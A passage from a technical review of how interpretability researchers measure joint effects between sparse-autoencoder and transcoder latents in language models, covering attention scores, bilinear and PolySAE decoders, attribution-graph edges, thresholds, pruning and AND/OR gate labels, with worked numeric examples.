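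Liu and Deng then apply a softmax across all latents in the dictionary to simulate attention between them. A latent is a "query specialist" if ten keys receive more than 95 per cent of its simulated attention in at least one head. A latent is a "key hub" if the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25 per cent of their attention on average. Liu and Deng find both kinds at every depth in the Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models they studied.

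In real attention, unlike in this simulated competition, positions compete and each position holds a sum of many latents. Liu and Deng also normalize each decoder direction on its own, which scales it up to the length of a whole activation. If a latent's contribution is actually a tenth of that length on each side, the true product is only a hundredth of the calculated one. The scores seem safer for ranking pairs than for measuring amounts of attention.

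To test the labels, Liu and Deng removed specialists and hubs one at a time, on prompts where they were highly active, and compared each with another latent active at the same position. In the median comparison, removing a query specialist changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the other latent, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, the range was 9 to 37 times. These large individual effects don't confirm any particular pair score. Confirming one would also require removing the query-side and key-side latents together.

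They also found that in most layers of the Gemma models, latents that promote a coherent set of output words had lower attention scores than other latents. A researcher who screens players by their direct effect on output words may therefore leave out many that interact through attention.

### Thresholds in ReLU layers

For MLPs, one measure of interaction comes from compact proofs, which are short proofs that a model's error stays below some bound. If latents combine additively, a proof can treat each one separately and still give a tight bound. Joint effects make the bound looser or the proof longer, so the looseness measures interaction. Researchers have derived this measure for crosscoders, which are dictionaries in which each latent describes several layers at once.

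The procedure for a ReLU layer compares how much two latents contribute to each neuron's input, as a ratio of absolute values averaged over the data. The reason for using a ratio becomes clear from the second difference. Let the latents contribute a and b, and let c be the rest of the neuron's input:

max(0, c + a + b) − max(0, c + a) − max(0, c + b) + max(0, c)

The size of this expression can't exceed the smaller of |a| and |b|, whatever c is. So if one latent contributes far more than the other at every neuron, their joint effect must be small compared with the larger contribution.

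However, this is only an upper limit. In the earlier example with the readout max(0, h − 1), latents A and B each contribute 0.6, so their ratio is 1 and the limit is 0.6 for any reconstruction error. But the true joint effect falls from 0.5 to 0 as the error rises from 0.5 to 1.

The corresponding assumption for attention is that a head behaves as if only the most strongly active latent were present. The measure compares a pair's query-key product with the average product across latents.

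These measures concern joint effects on the next layer's computation. They are most useful for ruling pairs out. If the smaller of the two features' contributions is negligible at every neuron, the pair can't interact much in that layer, though it may interact in a later one. This limit on interaction holds for ReLU but not for the gated MLPs common in current models, which multiply two projections of their input.

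### MLPs whose pair terms are exact

A bilinear MLP multiplies two linear projections of its input and applies no other nonlinearity. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) writes such a layer as (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates, followed by a linear map. Every output of the layer is therefore a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, so its pair terms are exact.

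If a researcher has an SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, the input to output latent c becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ βᶜᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ

plus terms for the bias and the reconstruction error. The zᵢ are the activations of the input latents, and the coefficients βᶜᵢⱼ come from the weights and the two dictionaries. Since βᶜᵢⱼ = βᶜⱼᵢ, the second difference of latents i and j is 2βᶜᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ on every background, and all higher-order differences are zero. Sampling coalitions to find joint effects at this point in the model would be a waste of compute. They stop being exact once the output latent applies its own threshold.

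Pearce and colleagues also show that the interactions can disappear with a different choice of players. For any single output direction, they find a set of input directions called eigenvectors, whose squared activations add up to the output with no cross terms. For example,

2ab = ½(a + b)² − ½(a − b)²

Both sides describe the same computation, but the left has an interaction between a and b, while the right is a sum of separate functions of a + b and a − b. The eigenvectors usually differ between output directions, so a single set can't remove the interactions from the whole layer.

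In a language model with bilinear layers, Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token when the current token is "not". Many output latents also correlated well with approximations using only a few eigenvectors. In models trained on images of handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. This is encouraging because interaction scores that changed with every run would be hard to interpret.

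The method requires a model trained with bilinear layers, but these layers don't seem to hurt performance much. Pearce and colleagues report equal loss for the same training time and marginally worse loss for the same amount of data. In such a model, the pair terms would be excellent for screening feature pairs, but they measure joint effects on only one MLP's output. Later layers can still amplify, cancel or add to those effects.

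### Sparse Jacobians

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the original MLP and looks for latents that make its computation simpler. It trains two SAEs together, one on the MLP's input and one on its output. Besides reconstruction error, the training penalises the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how much each output latent changes with a small change in each input latent. With k latents active on each side, at most k² entries can be nonzero, and the penalty pushes most of those towards zero.

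A Jacobian entry is an individual effect, so it is not an interaction in either sense. If the map between latents were linear, the entries would be constant and no two input latents could interact. But the linearity check mentioned earlier varies only one input latent at a time. The function ab is a straight line in either variable when the other is fixed, yet it consists entirely of a joint effect. Finding straight lines along single latents is therefore only weak evidence that their effects are additive.

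The Jacobian could still help select pairs. Two input latents that affect the same output latent are a reasonable candidate pair, and a sparse Jacobian leaves fewer such pairs. But like the gradient screens described earlier, it would miss latents that act together only after a large change.

### PolySAE: products in the decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that an ordinary SAE's additive decoder can't distinguish "Starbucks" from text that merely mentions stars and coffee, unless the dictionary has a separate latent for Starbucks. Their PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of two and three latents to the decoder.

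A separate direction for each of the 134 million pairs among 16,384 latents would take far too many parameters. The pair terms instead share a small number of coordinates, 64 for GPT-2 Small:

1. The decoder projects the latents' activations onto the shared coordinates.
2. It squares each coordinate. Squaring a sum such as a + b produces the product 2ab along with a² and b².
3. It multiplies each squared coordinate by a learned output direction and adds the results to the ordinary reconstruction.

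The triple terms use cubes in the same way. For GPT-2 Small, all this adds about 3 per cent to the number of parameters.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. The table shows results for the one that keeps the 64 largest activations at each token. The F1 score, out of 100, measures how well a single latent identifies properties such as a text's language or topic.

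| Model | Squared error, SAE | Squared error, PolySAE | F1, SAE | F1, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 75.9 | 81.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 | 1.65 | 67.7 | 68.4 |

Across all 12 combinations, F1 rose by about 8 points on average, so the product terms seem to lead the encoder to learn different and better latents. But PolySAE had lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE in only three of the 12 combinations, even though it has more parameters and could match an ordinary SAE by setting its product terms to zero. These results give little reason to think the products are necessary for reconstructing the activations.

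The coffee example comes from a sentence about Starbucks in an article on beer with espresso. A latent for "star" and a latent for "coffee" or "tea" were both active on the brand name, and the pair had a strong product term. The ordinary SAE's latent for the same token responded mainly to "Apple" and "Google". Other strong pairs combined "genetic" with "mod", as in "genetically-modified", and "surgery" with transgender topics.

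Koromilas and colleagues estimated how common such pairs are by having GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 pairs with non-negligible product terms. About 12 per cent scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching the combined meaning of the two latents. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair from the latents' top tokens and sentences where both were active. A pair could therefore score well just because both latents suit the sentences, regardless of what its product term does. Rating pairs with negligible product terms in the same way would show how often that happens.

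Koromilas and colleagues also argue that the product terms capture more than co-occurrence. The strength of a pair's term correlated at only 0.06 with how often the two latents were active together. For ordinary SAE latents, the covariance of their activations correlated at 0.82 with the same count. This comparison is uneven because covariance is calculated from activations, while the strength of a product term depends only on weights. Random weights would also give a correlation near zero.

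The PolySAE steering experiment comes closest to measuring an effect on behaviour. For each of 27 combined concepts, it added the ordinary decoder directions of both latents to GPT-2 Small's activations. When steered with PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a prompt about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". With the ordinary SAE's directions, it completed the prompt with "Trans Mountain". Steering raised the target word's rank in 71 per cent of 324 tests, and PolySAE beat the ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27 concepts.

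Koromilas and colleagues conclude that the learned interaction directions steer the model, but they steered with dᵢ + dⱼ, which doesn't include the product term's direction. Their comparison of two dictionaries also doesn't give a second difference, which would require steering with each direction alone. So PolySAE measures interaction in the first sense, as part of a reconstruction. Its product terms could supply candidate pairs for coalition tests, but it remains to be shown that strong terms predict joint effects on behaviour better than chance.

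### Claflin's integration features

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that activations hold two kinds of information: which concepts are present (identity) and how they combine (integration). Claflin first trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict its reconstruction error from its latents. This network, a neural factorization machine, has a linear part and a part made of products:

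Σ fᵢ fⱼ (vᵢ ⊙ vⱼ), with the sum over all pairs of latents

Here vᵢ is a learned list of 300 numbers for latent i. The linear part and the products together reduced the reconstruction error by about 23 per cent, but the products made up only 4.5 per cent of the correction.

Training everything together worked better, reducing the error by 41.3 per cent compared with the SAE alone. Claflin also measured how much the model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

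| Parts added to the SAE | Reduction in the excess change to predictions |
|---|---|
| Linear part only | 50.9% |
| Product part only | 8.6% |
| Both | 51.9% |

The products help when used alone, but adding them to the linear part improves the result by just one percentage point. In Claflin's formula, the linear part is a weighted sum of latent activations, as in an ordinary decoder, so most of the headline improvement is weak evidence for interactions. Claflin suggests that much larger SAEs might learn some of these linear combinations.

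Joint training also produced two groups of latents. Those with small weight vectors had 82.8 per cent of their weight in the integration parts, compared with 71.3 per cent for the others. Claflin takes this as a sign of specialisation, but the difference is modest, and both groups contribute to both functions.

Unlike most work on reconstruction, Claflin also tested behaviour. A second SAE, trained on the integration part of the first architecture, produced 7,500 "integration features". Claflin picked one that responded strongly to combinations of formality and emotion, fixed it at several values, and measured the logits of four groups of words, such as formal unemotional words and casual emotional ones. The effects of formality and emotion were not additive (p = 0.027). Fixing a feature that had not responded to these combinations produced no clear pattern.

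The result comes from a single feature, chosen from thousands for its sensitivity, and is only moderately significant. The comparison is between groups of words, not coalitions of latents. The result suggests that a direction built from products can influence later behaviour, but it doesn't measure the joint effect of the latents that form that direction. Claflin could not say what the feature meant, because the tokens that activated such features most were mainly punctuation and words like "that".

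### Coalitions when the decoder has products

When a dictionary includes product terms, removing either latent in a pair also removes their product. Suppose the readout is linear, A and B each add 1 to it, and their product adds 0.5. Then v(none) = 0, v(A) = v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 2.5, so the second difference is 0.5 even though the rest of the model is additive. Replacing an ordinary SAE with a PolySAE can therefore create nonzero interaction scores for the same model and prompt.

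A researcher could separate the two senses of interaction by treating the product term as a separate player, as with the reconstruction error. Removing only the product would show whether later layers use the extra direction. The second difference of A and B with the product absent would show how much their ordinary contributions interact in the rest of the model. In the example, the effect of removing the product is 0.5 and the second difference is 0.

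## What attribution-graph edges say about joint effects

Each edge in an attribution graph measures an individual effect, the amount one node adds to another's input. These amounts add up exactly because the method holds constant everything that could make them interact. Joint effects appear only when a latent's threshold is applied to its total input. For the same two edge values, the joint effect can therefore be positive, negative or zero, depending on the latent's other inputs.

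### How an edge is computed

Ameisen and colleagues run the model on one prompt, then rewrite the model as a local replacement model, in which CLT latents replace the MLPs. They fix the reconstruction errors, attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from that run. On that prompt, the rewritten model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the latents' thresholds.

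The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) sums over all linear paths from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head. The head multiplies the vector by the fixed attention weight and by the matrix that determines what it copies. Paths through other latents don't count towards the edge and appear in the graph as chains of several edges. In matrix form,

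w(s→t) = Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ, with the sum over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads

Here dₛ(ℓ) is the source's decoder direction for layer ℓ, and eₜ is the target's encoder direction. J(ℓ) is the matrix of derivatives between where the source writes at layer ℓ and where the target reads, with MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators treated as constants. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for CLTs, uses the same product.

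For example, suppose a source has an activation of 2, and its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the target's encoder direction along the residual stream. One head also attends to the source's token with an attention weight of 0.5. After the head's matrix is applied, the dot product is 0.4, so this path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total weight from source to target is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the edge is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

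Token embeddings and reconstruction errors are also sources, and output logits are also targets. An error node has no incoming edges because nothing in the rewritten model computes it. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the number of passes grows only linearly with the number of active latents.

The construction also works outside language models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied it to FLUX.1, an image generator with separate streams for text and image tokens. They collect biases and other fixed terms in a separate constant, so the edges add up exactly to the target's input minus that constant.

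### The inputs form a game without interactions

To treat this as a game, let the sources be the players, keep each one either at its original activation or at zero, and let the value function be the target's input before its threshold. For a coalition S, that input is

hₜ(S) = c + Σ A(s→t), with the sum over the sources s in S

where c contains the constant and every source that isn't a player. Adding source i changes the input by A(i→t), regardless of which other sources are present. Each source's Shapley value is therefore its edge, and so is its Banzhaf value. Every second difference is zero, as is every difference of higher order.

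This holds only for zero-ablation. If an absent source takes a reference value r instead, its Shapley value becomes (aₛ − r) · w(s→t), which can differ a lot from the edge. The interactions are still zero.

### What the threshold adds

A CLT latent outputs its input h if h exceeds a threshold and outputs 0 otherwise. As a hypothetical example, suppose a target latent has a threshold of 1, sources A and B each have an edge of 0.6 to it, and its other inputs sum to c. The value function is now the target's output.

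| Other inputs c | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0 |

With no other input, the target turns on only when both sources are active. If an error node adds 0.5, either source alone turns the target on, and the joint effect becomes negative. If the other inputs alone exceed the threshold, the sources are additive. Each edge is 0.6 in all three cases. Ma and colleagues' additivity residual for single effects is 0.33 in the first row, about 0.04 in the second and 0 in the third.

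These effects can be larger than those of an ordinary ReLU. As noted earlier, the joint effect for a ReLU neuron can't exceed the smaller of the two contributions, which is 0.6 here. The joint effect in the first row exceeds 0.6 because the latent's output jumps from 0 to more than 1 as soon as the input crosses the threshold.

Although two edges can't reveal their joint effect, the whole list of incoming edges can. Let a and b be two positive edges, with a the larger, and let m be the margin, the amount by which the target's total input h exceeds its threshold. With every other source present, the second difference follows from comparing the edges with the margin:

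| Comparison | Effect of removal on the target | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| a + b is less than m | stays on without both | 0 |
| Each is less than m, but a + b is not | stays on without either one, turns off without both | a + b − h |
| Only b is less than m | turns off without A, stays on without B | b |
| Neither is less than m | turns off without either one | h |

In the example with c = 0.5, the total input is 1.7 and the margin is 0.7. Each edge is smaller than the margin but their sum isn't, so the second difference is 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5, as before.

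A researcher who has the unpruned graph and the thresholds can thus calculate direct joint effects on any active latent without running the model again. Sampling other backgrounds takes only additions and comparisons, so it is easy even for a target with hundreds of sources. The same arithmetic extends to inactive latents. Mazur and colleagues note that the decomposition of a latent's input remains informative when the latent is off. That would help in studying suppressed latents, but the researcher must still decide which inactive latents to examine.

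### Three games for one prompt

These calculations describe the local replacement model, whose joint effects can differ from those of the original model. A researcher could define three different games on the same latents, and it helps to distinguish them.

- In the linear game, sources keep their original activations when present, and v is the target's input before its threshold. The edges describe this game completely.
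- In the replacement game, the researcher removes latents from the local replacement model and recomputes every later latent, including its threshold. Attention patterns, denominators and errors stay fixed, and v can be a later activation or a logit.
- In the original-model game, the researcher removes the latents' contributions from the real model and lets its MLPs, attention and normalization respond.

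| Source of joint effects | Linear game | Replacement game | Original-model game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of later latents | no | yes | no, the real MLP neurons act instead |
| Chains from one player through another | no | yes | yes |
| Changes in the reconstruction error | no | no | yes |
| Changes in attention patterns | no | no | yes |
| Changes in normalization denominators | no | no | yes |

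The replacement game includes the effects within particular latents described in earlier sections, such as a lookup-table latent's dependence on two digits. Latents that were inactive on the original prompt can turn on in this game, provided the researcher recomputes them too.

Normalization shows how a joint effect can disappear between the games. Suppose the target reads one component of the activation after the model has divided the whole vector by its length. Latent A adds 3 to that component, latent B adds 12 at right angles to it, and the rest of the vector has length 4 at right angles to both. Without B, the target receives 3/5 = 0.6 from A. With B, it receives 3/13, or about 0.23. Without A it receives nothing, so the second difference is −0.37. The replacement model keeps the denominator at 13, which leaves A with an edge of 0.23, B with an edge of zero and the pair with no joint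 effect. (For a target with a threshold, these numbers are its inputs.)

Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed omit more than small corrections, as the "Aunt Sally" example showed. On a multiple-choice prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but had no path from the date that made B correct. QK attributions measure some of the omitted effects.

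### Thresholds that the MLP doesn't have

In the replacement game, joint effects depend on where the transcoder's thresholds lie. Training makes the transcoder's output match the MLP's, but it doesn't require the two to respond the same way when a source is removed.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons they replace. Some latents have encoder and decoder directions that closely match those of one MLP neuron. In late layers, these latents account for a substantial share of latent activations, often more than half. The remaining latents vary more between training runs, and their derivatives don't match the MLP's. A joint effect is the change in one source's effect when another is removed, so latents with the wrong individual derivatives seem unlikely to give the right joint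 effects.

Even a latent that matches a neuron has a different nonlinearity. The models in this study use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is a gated value multiplied by a second projection of the input. When the activation is high, this is roughly a plain product g · u. If source A adds g_A and u_A to the two factors, and B adds g_B and u_B, their second difference is

g_A u_B + g_B u_A

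on every background in that range. A transcoder latent well above its threshold gives zero. The reverse happens near the threshold, where the latent jumps and the neuron changes smoothly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such latents were active only about a third as often as their matching neurons, so the latent is often off while the neuron still responds to its inputs.

Matching latents are much rarer in early layers, so joint effects calculated there are probably the least reliable. Better reconstruction won't necessarily make them more reliable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction for their output, the resulting model matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed MLP outputs less accurately.

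A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also change which chains of latents appear in the graph. On a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven "Copenhagen" latents in a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer. The CLT merged them into latents in layer 1. The graph with separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other across layers, which the CLT graph could not show. If the original model works this way, removing both groups could have a joint effect that is absent from the CLT's replacement game.

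### Influence scores and pruning

Complete graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers rank nodes by their influence on the output and remove most of them. Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge with its absolute value and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. If M is the matrix of the results, the influence of one node on another is the corresponding entry of

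M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

with I the identity matrix. M covers direct edges, M² paths of two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its normalized edges, and the influence score adds up the strengths of all paths.

Taking absolute values discards the difference between promotion and inhibition. If latent A raises a logit by 1 through one path and lowers it by 1 through another, its net effect is zero, but both paths add to its influence. Even the original signs don't determine joint effects. In the threshold example, A and B each have a normalized edge of 0.50 when they are the only inputs and 0.35 when an error node adds 0.5. Their joint effect is positive in one case and negative in the other, but the sign can't be inferred from either number. If two latents have no path between them, the influence of the pair is the sum of their separate influences.

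A latent with low influence can still be necessary. Suppose a target with a threshold of 1 receives 0.95 from A and 0.1 from B. B supplies less than a tenth of the input, but the total is only 1.05, so removing B turns the target off. The default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the logits, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of the influence in the graph that remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, and it could easily discard B.

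Pruning also removes the terms needed to calculate the margin, but storing each target's total input and threshold beforehand solves this. Mazur and colleagues preserve more than usual by never pruning error nodes and by collecting the contributions of unexplored latents in separate nodes, so the total stays nearly the same. They also merge a latent's nodes across token positions, which keeps the sum of its effects but can hide positive and negative effects that cancel.

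Influence can also be a poor way to choose latents for a joint intervention. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to switch Gemma-2-2B's output from one US state capital to another by suppressing latents for the original state and amplifying latents for the new one. Intervening on groups of latents that responded to the relevant concepts succeeded for 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs of states. Intervening on the highest-influence latents, with total influence matched, succeeded for 4.2 per cent. Part of the gap may not be due to interactions, since high-influence latents can represent things that both prompts share, such as the word "capital".

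### How well edges predict interventions

Influence scores predict the effect of removing a single latent fairly well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graph, one at a time, and measured the change in later latents' activations. The size of the change had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence score. In a similar test on the model's output distribution, influence predicted the effect of a removal better than direct edges or activation did.

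Neither test measured a joint effect. The 0.72 also compares only the sizes of effects, since influence has no sign.

A broader test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model, with attention patterns fixed in both, and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. If the error is normalized by the squared length of the original model's change, 0.4 means that the difference between the two changes is about 63 per cent as long as the original model's change. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, even the best rescaling of the replacement model's change would leave an error of 0.36, so most of the discrepancy at that layer seems to be in direction rather than size.

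The errors compounded over further layers, especially in the size of the change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization denominators are responsible. With larger dictionaries, the direction became slightly less accurate and the size much less accurate.

These figures are more worrying for joint effects than for individual ones, because a second difference combines four runs and is often small compared with the changes it is calculated from. If removing A and removing B each change an activation by 1, and their joint effect is 0.2, an error of 63 per cent in each change could easily hide it. The errors might partly cancel, but no result above shows that they do. So the replacement model is a reasonable way to find candidate pairs, at least when the two are a layer or two apart, but a poor substitute for measuring their joint effects directly.

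An experiment that holds attention fixed and changes a source up to the layer where the target reads is bound to confirm a direct edge, because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Only effects that pass through other latents provide a real test.

Such indirect effects can be large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studies how Qwen-3 models choose "a" or "an" before producing the next word, such as "accountant". Removing the latents for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made "an" much more likely where the model had failed. Both effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other latents, which suggests that later latents for saying "a" or "an" mediate much of the effect. A planned-word latent and one of these later latents would probably interact in the replacement game, as in any chain,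 but they would not interact in the linear game.

The size of the error nodes limits all of these predictions. Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through latents. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through latents rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that comes from nodes other than error nodes. On one representative prompt, the largest CLT for the 18-layer test model had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

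These scores can fall when the model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports the effect of editing a fact in a model's weights while keeping the original CLT. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score dropped by a median of about 0.3, while the completeness score dropped by only about 0.06. The paper attributes the gap to error nodes absorbing what the CLT could no longer represent. Neither score changed much on neighbouring prompts. For joint effects, a larger error means that more of c is a constant, and the threshold example shows that a constant of 0.5 can reverse a sign.

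### Interventions on groups

Researchers usually test attribution graphs by changing a whole group of latents at once. Ameisen and colleagues call these groups supernodes. In the earlier acronym example, suppressing either the "Digital" group or the "Analytics" group alone reduced the activation of latents for saying "DA". As with the digit latents in the addition example, these separate suppressions aren't enough to calculate a second difference. The results are consistent with a target that needs both words, a target that adds their contributions, and many cases in between.

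They also tend to reverse the sign of a group's activations instead of setting them to zero, because zeroing often has too little effect on the output. Reversal changes each activation by twice as much as zeroing does, which can change the apparent relation between sources. In the threshold example with c = 0.5, removing A leaves the target on, with an input of 1.1. Reversing A lowers the target's input to 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.5 and turns it off, so A looks necessary even though B alone is enough. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes the size of an interaction even harder to estimate.

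Birardi and Paulo come closer to a joint measurement. They divided the latents into three groups, for the city, the state and the capital, and changed the groups in every combination while attention responded normally. For each pair of states, they recorded which combination worked best. Changing all three groups was best in only 15 per cent of cases, and a smaller combination was best in the other successful cases. Leaving out the first group also worked better in the other three subjects they tested, which all involved facts such as authors or company founders.

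If every group helped and the effects were additive, changing all three would always be best, so at least one of those assumptions is false. One group might be harmful by itself. The changes may also have been too strong, since Birardi and Paulo amplified latents 20-fold by default, but most successful changes used factors near 2.4 or 6.9. The 15 per cent is not a success rate for changing all three groups, because when several combinations worked, only the one with the largest logit margin counted.

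The seven combinations and the unedited run are the eight coalitions of a three-player game. If all eight use the same strength, measuring the target capital's logit at a fixed position in each would be enough to compute every second difference and the three-way dividend. Birardi and Paulo report success rates and best margins instead. Their data might already allow this calculation for some pairs of states, which would show whether harm comes from a single group or from combining groups.

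### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Labeling how each node combines its inputs is one way to add joint effects to a graph. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The paper's nodes are attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, but the definitions also apply to latents.

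They find the gates with two kinds of intervention. Noising starts from a run on the normal prompt and replaces one input with its value from an altered prompt. Denoising starts from a run on the altered prompt and restores one input to its normal value. Like the removal and addition screens described earlier, noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates. An edge that only noising finds therefore belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

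*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a one-layer toy transformer that implements an OR gate. Two attention heads supply x and y to the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which outputs 1 if either head outputs 1. None of the paper's three circuit discovery methods identified both heads.

The next table applies the gate test to this function and to the threshold example, with zero as the altered value.

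| Case | Drop from removing A | Gain from adding A alone | Gate label | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, c = 0 | 1.2 | 0 | AND | +1.2 |
| Threshold, c = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | ADDER | −0.5 |
| Threshold, c = 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ADDER | 0 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 0 | 1 | OR | −1 |

The labels are coarser than the scores. With c = 0.5, both interventions detect A, so it gets an ADDER label despite its negative joint effect with B. Keeping the scores would avoid this, because with two players the drop minus the gain equals the second difference. With more players, it equals the sum of all dividends that A shares with others. Two runs per latent, plus two shared baselines, would therefore show which latents have a nonzero total joint effect. They wouldn't identify a latent's partners, and they could miss joint effects whose positive and negative dividends cancel.

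Chen and colleagues tested their labels by removing one or two edges into the same node and measuring the damage as the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. This pattern supports the labels, but for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits. Removing two additive inputs could therefore do four times the damage of removing one, so damage greater than the sum of the separate effects isn't evidence of an interaction.

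They also found that OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, which makes sense if those heads are backups for each other. AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. The share of each gate type is less informative because it varies with the method. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while a method based on learned masks found far more ADDER edges in the same model. Additive edges can also be mislabeled if the noising and denoising circuits differ in size, so Chen and colleagues keep the two about equally large.

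### Hyperedges

A hyperedge connects more than two nodes, so it can represent a joint effect as a separate quantity. In the threshold example with c = 0, A and B each have an individual effect of 0 on the target's output, and the hyperedge from the pair has a value of 1.2. With c = 0.5, the individual effects are 1.1 each and the hyperedge is −0.5. These values are dividends, and in both cases they add up to the target's activation. However, the individual effects no longer equal the linear edges of 0.6.

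This becomes impractical when a latent has a threshold and many inputs. Suppose ten sources each contribute 0.15 to a latent with a threshold of 1. The latent turns on only when at least seven are present, so every set of six or fewer has a dividend of zero, and pairwise hyperedges would all be zero. There are 120 sets of seven, each with a dividend of 1.05, and larger sets need further corrections. The pairs' second differences are also zero when all the other sources are present, because the latent stays on after losing any two.

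For a target like this, it would be simpler to display the margin beside the node. The total input is 1.5 and the margin is 0.5, so the latent stays on if any three of its sources are removed and turns off if any four are. The margin and the complete list of edges together describe every direct joint effect on that latent in the replacement game. Hyperedges would then be most useful for joint effects the margin doesn't capture, such as when a query latent and a key latent together determine where a head attends. A researcher could reserve them for pairs whose joint effect also appears in the original model when attention and normalization are allowed to change.
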